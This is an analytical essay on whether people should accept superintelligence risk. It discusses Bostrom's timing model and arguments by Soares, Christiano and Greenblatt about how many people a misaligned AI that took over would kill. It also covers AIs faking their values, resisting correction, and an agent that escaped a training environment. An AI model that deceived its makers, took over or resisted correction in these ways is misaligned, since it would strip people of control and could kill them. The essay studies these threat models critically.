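Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, that society must preserve individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up this control. The loss of control by humanity as a whole that they want to avoid is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. Even a world under a single human dictator would avoid disenfranchisement, but their mention of individual agency suggests that they want more than this.

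They also don't treat alignment as enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". Aguirre makes the same point, and it means they would not be satisfied with a benevolent AI that gave people what they wanted. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman had already told The New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and that it could happen by accident as well as by design.

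In an earlier post on X, Altman opposed a future in which people only do tasks that AI systems decide to reward. People in that future would be busy and perhaps needed, so his objection must be that they wouldn't set the goals. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, replies that this future has arrived, because developers who refuse to use AI tools will lose their jobs to colleagues who use them. That overstates the case, since managers, not AI systems, still reward those colleagues. But O'Shei describes the same pressure as Kulveit and colleagues, in which everyone is free to refuse but would lose too much by doing so.

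Altman and Brockman propose to relieve that pressure by having AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't.

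So the proposal, like the shares and the votes, leaves open who would enforce it. OpenAI does offer its own conduct as evidence of good faith. Constantin reports that when an AI agent got out of a closed training environment in September, the company temporarily stopped work on its strongest models and said it did so "at a real competitive cost".

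## Comparing aligned and misaligned outcomes for people now alive

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would rather go without superintelligence than give up control to get it. But about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases or ageing that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk people now alive should accept for the chance of such a cure.

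Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. Other writers have compared AI development to Russian roulette, but a player who puts down the revolver is safe. Bostrom thinks people are more like a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have dangerous surgery.

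### How much risk Bostrom's model allows

Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. An aligned superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

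Let *x* be the chance that launching a superintelligence now kills everybody at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That limit depends on how much people care about the distant part of their lives. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He allows for this with a formula from economics, on which 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, although they are 35 times as long. He also considers people who value each year 3% less than the one before. For them, the long life is worth about 33 years at today's value and the ordinary one about 18. Applied to a choice between launching now and never launching, his formulas give these limits:

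| Assumption | Highest chance of death worth accepting |
|---|---|
| People live 1,400 years and value every year equally | 97% |
| The same, but extra years matter less to those who already have many | 93% |
| People value each year 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| The same, but life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |
| People value every year equally, but live only 60 years instead of 40 | 33% |

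People could also wait for the technology to become safer. If the risk is 50% today and researchers can remove a twentieth of what remains each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of almost nine years, followed by a launch at a risk of 32%. After that, another year of research would lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and 68% of them would otherwise have survived the launch, so about 1.7% of people would die because of the delay.

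Bostrom uses the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for his view that the best time to pause is after developers have built a system but before they deploy it fully, because they can then study the actual system.

These averages hide conflicts between people. A woman of 85 might well die during the nine-year wait, while her grandson could wait with little risk. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. The grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, and he may prefer an earlier one for hers, but Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

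### What the model leaves out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being and ignores their other preferences. Haggstrom expects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but Haggstrom fears that powerful people will use it as if it did.

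Bostrom can reasonably examine the interests of existing people separately, but those people also have wishes about what happens after they die. A couple may hope for great-grandchildren, and a historian may hope somebody will read her books in 200 years. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that people can have such wishes, but his formulas include only the length and quality of their own lives.

The omission becomes obvious when the risk is high. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. His simple model therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of a random 97% of people. Hardly anyone would accept killing nearly eight billion people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet those survivors could at least have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble would most likely leave nobody. Life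 expectancy is the same in both cases, so it can't explain what is wrong with either.

Some people may not want 1,400 years. Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy. He replies that extra years seem unattractive now because they often bring illness and loneliness, and that many old people value them highly even so. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that ill people of that age want to go on living, but weaker evidence about whether anybody would want to reach 900. People who stayed healthy could presumably decide that for themselves as they got older.

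### Would a misaligned AI spare people?

Bostrom's limit of 97% applies to the chance that AI kills everyone. A misaligned AI might not do that, so he suggests that the tolerable chance of *misalignment* could plausibly be as high as 100%. This follows from his assumptions. If a misaligned AI were certain to take over and left only 3% of people alive, for 1,400 years each, the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have left now.

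However, misalignment is worth accepting on these terms only if the AI actively looks after at least a few survivors, giving them the new medicine. If it merely left them alone, they would have their ordinary 40 years, and the average for everyone would be below 40 unless the AI spared everyone.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could burn the biosphere for energy, and if it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. It would also have reason to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. He notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after cars arrived, and that many of the remaining horses exist because people like having them around.

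Christiano replied under the post in April 2023 that an AI would need to care only a tiny amount to save people. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion by about a month, and that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing humanity. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

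He still thinks a takeover would have a roughly even chance of killing billions. AI systems at war with each other might seize whatever they could, and a fairly weak AI might have to kill people to win.

Soares is not reassured, because he thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also warns that an AI with some interest in humans might prefer an improved version of them. In the same way, people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and the result might contain few of the original animals.

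Bostrom also cites Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which doubts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous. She notes that human values differ from person to person, and that an AI trained on human examples might end up close to them. Yudkowsky once argued that an AI whose values lacked only a sense of boredom might fill the future with one pleasant moment, endlessly repeated. Grace replies that programs trained to draw faces don't leave out the nose. She admits that an AI might pretend to have the values its makers wanted while its real ones were arbitrarily different. Her argument is therefore more encouraging about mild misalignment than about an AI that has already deceived people and taken over.

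In the third of Bostrom's sources, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of living people would die on average, with a 25% chance that everybody would. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or expect a reward from someone else who did, such as aliens they met later. But an AI that was impatient, competing with other AIs or disorganised might let people die anyway.

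Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and their topic as very speculative. One reader who found his reasoning sensible still put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Since people who agree on so much of the argument differ this widely, Bostrom can fairly say that extinction is far from certain, but nobody can put much trust in a figure of 50%.

People who survive might not live well either. Greenblatt estimates that an AI would need more resources to preserve the Earth's environment than to keep people in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Keeping them only as computer emulations of their brains would take even fewer resources. So an AI might care enough about people to keep them alive, but not enough to preserve the environment they live in.

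### The parity argument

People who expect to survive might wonder what alignment would gain them. Neither kind of superintelligence would need them, and it is tempting to infer that they would be equally powerless under both:

1. People who survive under a misaligned superintelligence have no control.
2. People who live under an aligned superintelligence are not needed.
3. People who are not needed have no control.
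4. So people have no control in either case.
5. So control gives people now alive no reason to prefer an aligned superintelligence.

Premise 1 is true if "control" means the final say over how civilisation develops. A takeover, as Greenblatt defines it, leaves the AIs with effectively all power. The survivors might still choose their spouses, elect mayors or even govern the whole Earth, but only as long as the AIs let them.

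Premise 2 is close to what Bostrom means by deep redundancy. It has exceptions, such as a grandson's visits to his grandmother, which no machine can replace. But these exceptions give people little control, since a grandmother's wish to see her grandson gives him no influence over an army of robots. An aligned superintelligence may take years to make everyone redundant, but the argument can start from when it has done so.

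Premise 3 is false as a general rule. The ferry company's retired owner isn't needed, but she can still sack her managers. The argument seems plausible because it moves from "nobody needs their work" to "nobody has to listen to them".

Someone could repair the argument by saying that people who are not needed *tend* to lose control. There are good reasons to think so, since they can no longer strike and may not understand what the machines are doing. But a tendency doesn't establish parity between aligned and misaligned outcomes. If people had a 30% chance of keeping the final say under an aligned superintelligence and almost none under a misaligned one, control would still be a reason to prefer alignment, though a weaker one than if they were certain to keep it.

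If people wanted to keep the final say, an aligned superintelligence would have a reason to help them. It could explain its plans more simply, warn them when they were becoming too dependent, or refuse to take over a decision they would later regret giving up. A misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to stop people from regaining power, because they might use that power to change its goals.

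Parity holds only if an aligned superintelligence would leave people with as little chance of control as a misaligned one. Anthony Aguirre comes close to saying it would, but he allows that engineers might find a way to build a superintelligence that people could control.

If Aguirre's pessimism is right, step 5 follows, but step 5 is only the claim that *control* is no reason to prefer alignment. People could still have other reasons to prefer it, just as passengers with equally little control over two pilots have an excellent reason to prefer the one who is trying to land.

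### An illustrative comparison

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose an aligned superintelligence gives everyone 1,400 good years, while a misaligned one kills half of all people and leaves the survivors with lives that are just as long but half as good. If two years at half quality count as one good year, the average under the misaligned AI is 0.5 × 1,400 × 0.5 = 350 quality-adjusted years. Suppose also that losing control makes any life 20% worse.

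| | Aligned | Misaligned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring control | 1,400 | 350 | 1,050 |
| People lose control only under misaligned AI | 1,400 | 280 | 1,120 |
| People lose control under both | 1,120 | 280 | 840 |

If people lose control only under the misaligned AI, the gap is 1,120 years. Only 70 of those come from the loss of control, and the rest come from the deaths and the poorer lives. If people lose control under both, the gap narrows to 840 years, because a 20% loss removes more years from the larger, aligned total. But the aligned outcome is still four times as good, as it was when control was ignored.

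So losing control in both cases does little to change which superintelligence people should prefer. It is mainly a reason not to launch one at all, because it makes both launches 20% worse and leaves life without superintelligence unchanged. Robert Sparrow's argument supports the same conclusion.

In these units, however, Sparrow's objection looks weak. People who lost control under an aligned superintelligence would still have 1,120 adjusted years, compared with the 40 they can expect without one. Losing control would have to take away 97% of the value of their lives for not launching to be the better choice for them. Very few people in unfree countries would say their lives are worth only 3% of what they would be in a free country.

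The objection is stronger for people who care less about the distant future. Someone who values each year 3% less than the one before should refuse even a superintelligence that is certain to be aligned if losing control would make life at least 44% worse. If there were also a 20% chance of misalignment, with the deaths and poorer lives of the example, a loss of about a third would be enough. A committed republican might well put the loss that high.

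Some people would also refuse to say how many years of life their freedom is worth. Many have risked death for their country's independence, though each could expect only one vote in millions afterwards. They evidently cared about whether their people governed themselves, not only about their own influence. Others care less about self-government, and someone who has always lived under a dictator might not notice much difference if an AI took the dictator's place.

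A commenter on a post by Soares thought most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones are killed than about who controls the universe. Soares doubted this and suspected that people who say so would realise on reflection that they were mistaken. The commenter is probably right about what most people would say today. But even someone who cares only about her family has an interest in who controls the machines that keep them alive.

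### Where the outcomes may differ

Loss of purpose would be a similar problem whether a superintelligence was aligned or misaligned. An engineer who wants a city to depend on her would be disappointed in both cases, because the AI could supply the water without her. One exception is that a misaligned AI might leave survivors on a reserve with no help from machines, where they would have to grow their own food and nurse their own sick. Their work would be badly needed, but many of them would die of illnesses that an aligned AI could have cured.

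The AI's goals make a larger difference. An aligned superintelligence, like the attentive king, changes course when people's wishes change. A misaligned one may give people what they want as long as this barely interferes with its own goals. If it left them the Earth and later found a better use for the planet, it would give their wishes little weight because it cares little about them.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future and include them in the legal system. He thinks they will probably be conscious and share human moral concepts, and he compares them to children, who also grow up to have their own values. This may be reasonable from an impartial point of view, but the comparison is weaker for people now alive, because parents don't usually expect their children to take their property while they are still using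 it. Barnett is also describing AIs that receive only *some* control under the law, which is very different from a takeover.

Grace also argues that other people's values will shape most of the future anyway, and that many of those people disagree with her about nearly everything. If an AI's values fell within the human range, she might do no worse under it than under them. This narrows the difference between aligned and slightly misaligned AI, but the argument doesn't apply to an AI whose goals no human shares.

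Consent depends more on how people launch an AI than on whether it is aligned. In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom had never been asked. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Even if 60% agreed, more than three billion people would not have.

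A superintelligence can be aligned even if nobody agreed to its creation. A company could launch one in secret and everybody might be delighted with the result, but the company would still have risked their lives without asking. Misalignment adds a further problem, because people who voted for an AI they thought would serve them would not have consented to it taking over.

Security becomes more important as lives become longer. Suppose a misaligned AI treats everyone well but has a 0.1% chance each year of killing them all. The risk over a few days would be tiny, but it would reduce the 1,400-year life expectancy that Bostrom uses to about 580 years. A 1% chance each year would reduce it to 93. The same arithmetic applies to an aligned AI whose goals might drift, so being aligned at launch isn't enough. People would be safer if they could correct the AI later, which is a practical reason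 to want the final say, even for someone who doesn't value it for its own sake.

Welfare could differ most, because survival under a misaligned AI might be worse than death. Greenblatt mentions this possibility. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent, for example by rewiring them to approve of it. Bostrom's formula contains only positive values for quality of life, so it can't represent someone who would be better off dead.

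Including such lives can reduce the 350 years in the illustrative example to zero. Suppose each survivor has a one-in-three chance of a life as bad as the aligned one is good, and otherwise has a life half as good as the aligned one. The average quality is then 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 × 1 = 0. Nobody knows whether the real chance is close to one in three. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that AIs would actively want to harm people, but he can't rule it out, partly because an AI might use people's suffering as a threat against somebody else.

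### Generous machines and selfish owners

So far, every difference in welfare has favoured the aligned superintelligence, but that need not be true in every case. A misaligned AI might want to fill distant galaxies with some kind of crystal and also care slightly about people. It could take over without killing anyone, cure every disease, give each person a large house by the sea and never interfere in local politics. This would take less than a billionth of its resources.

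People now alive would get as many quality-adjusted years under this AI as under an aligned one. If nobody could remove the aligned one either, Sparrow would say people had a master in both cases. Someone who cared only about her own life, and was sure the AI would stay kind, would have no strong reason to prefer alignment. Someone who hoped her descendants would one day explore those galaxies would have a reason, because the galaxies would be full of crystal.

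But people can't choose this AI in advance. If developers knew how to make an AI reliably generous to people, they would already have solved a good part of the alignment problem and could use the same methods to aim for something better. Otherwise, they would have to take whatever misaligned AI they got. A person deciding today must therefore compare alignment with the whole range of misaligned outcomes, including the ones where she dies.

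Even an aligned superintelligence can fail most people. If it faithfully serves the 500 people who own the company that built it, it is aligned with them, but the other eight billion have no more say over it than they would over the crystal-maker. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in a successful launch, might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions outside the scope of his paper. His figure of 1,400 years for everyone depends on whoever controls the AI being willing to share the medicine.

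The owners would probably share some of their wealth. Christiano's argument about cost applies to them too, since they could make everyone rich for a tiny fraction of what they had, and most people care enough about strangers to give up a good deal more than that. But human owners may also want revenge on old enemies, or want other people to admire and obey them, and an indifferent machine like the crystal-maker would have no such motives.

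| Kind of superintelligence | Whose goals it pursues | Who might be able to overrule it | Why an ordinary person would live well, if she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the public | Everybody's | The public | It pursues what she wants |
| Aligned with a few owners | The owners' | The owners | The owners choose to share |
| Misaligned but generous | Its own | Nobody | It happens to care about people a little |
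| Misaligned and indifferent | Its own | Nobody | She probably wouldn't live at all |

An ordinary person clearly does best if the superintelligence is aligned with the public and worst if it is indifferent. The two outcomes in between, a superintelligence aligned only with its owners and a misaligned but generous one, are harder to rank. She might reasonably prefer the generous machine if the owners despised her, but prefer decent owners if nobody understood why the machine was generous. The owners' one clear advantage is that they are human, so she and everyone else would at least know how to argue with them.
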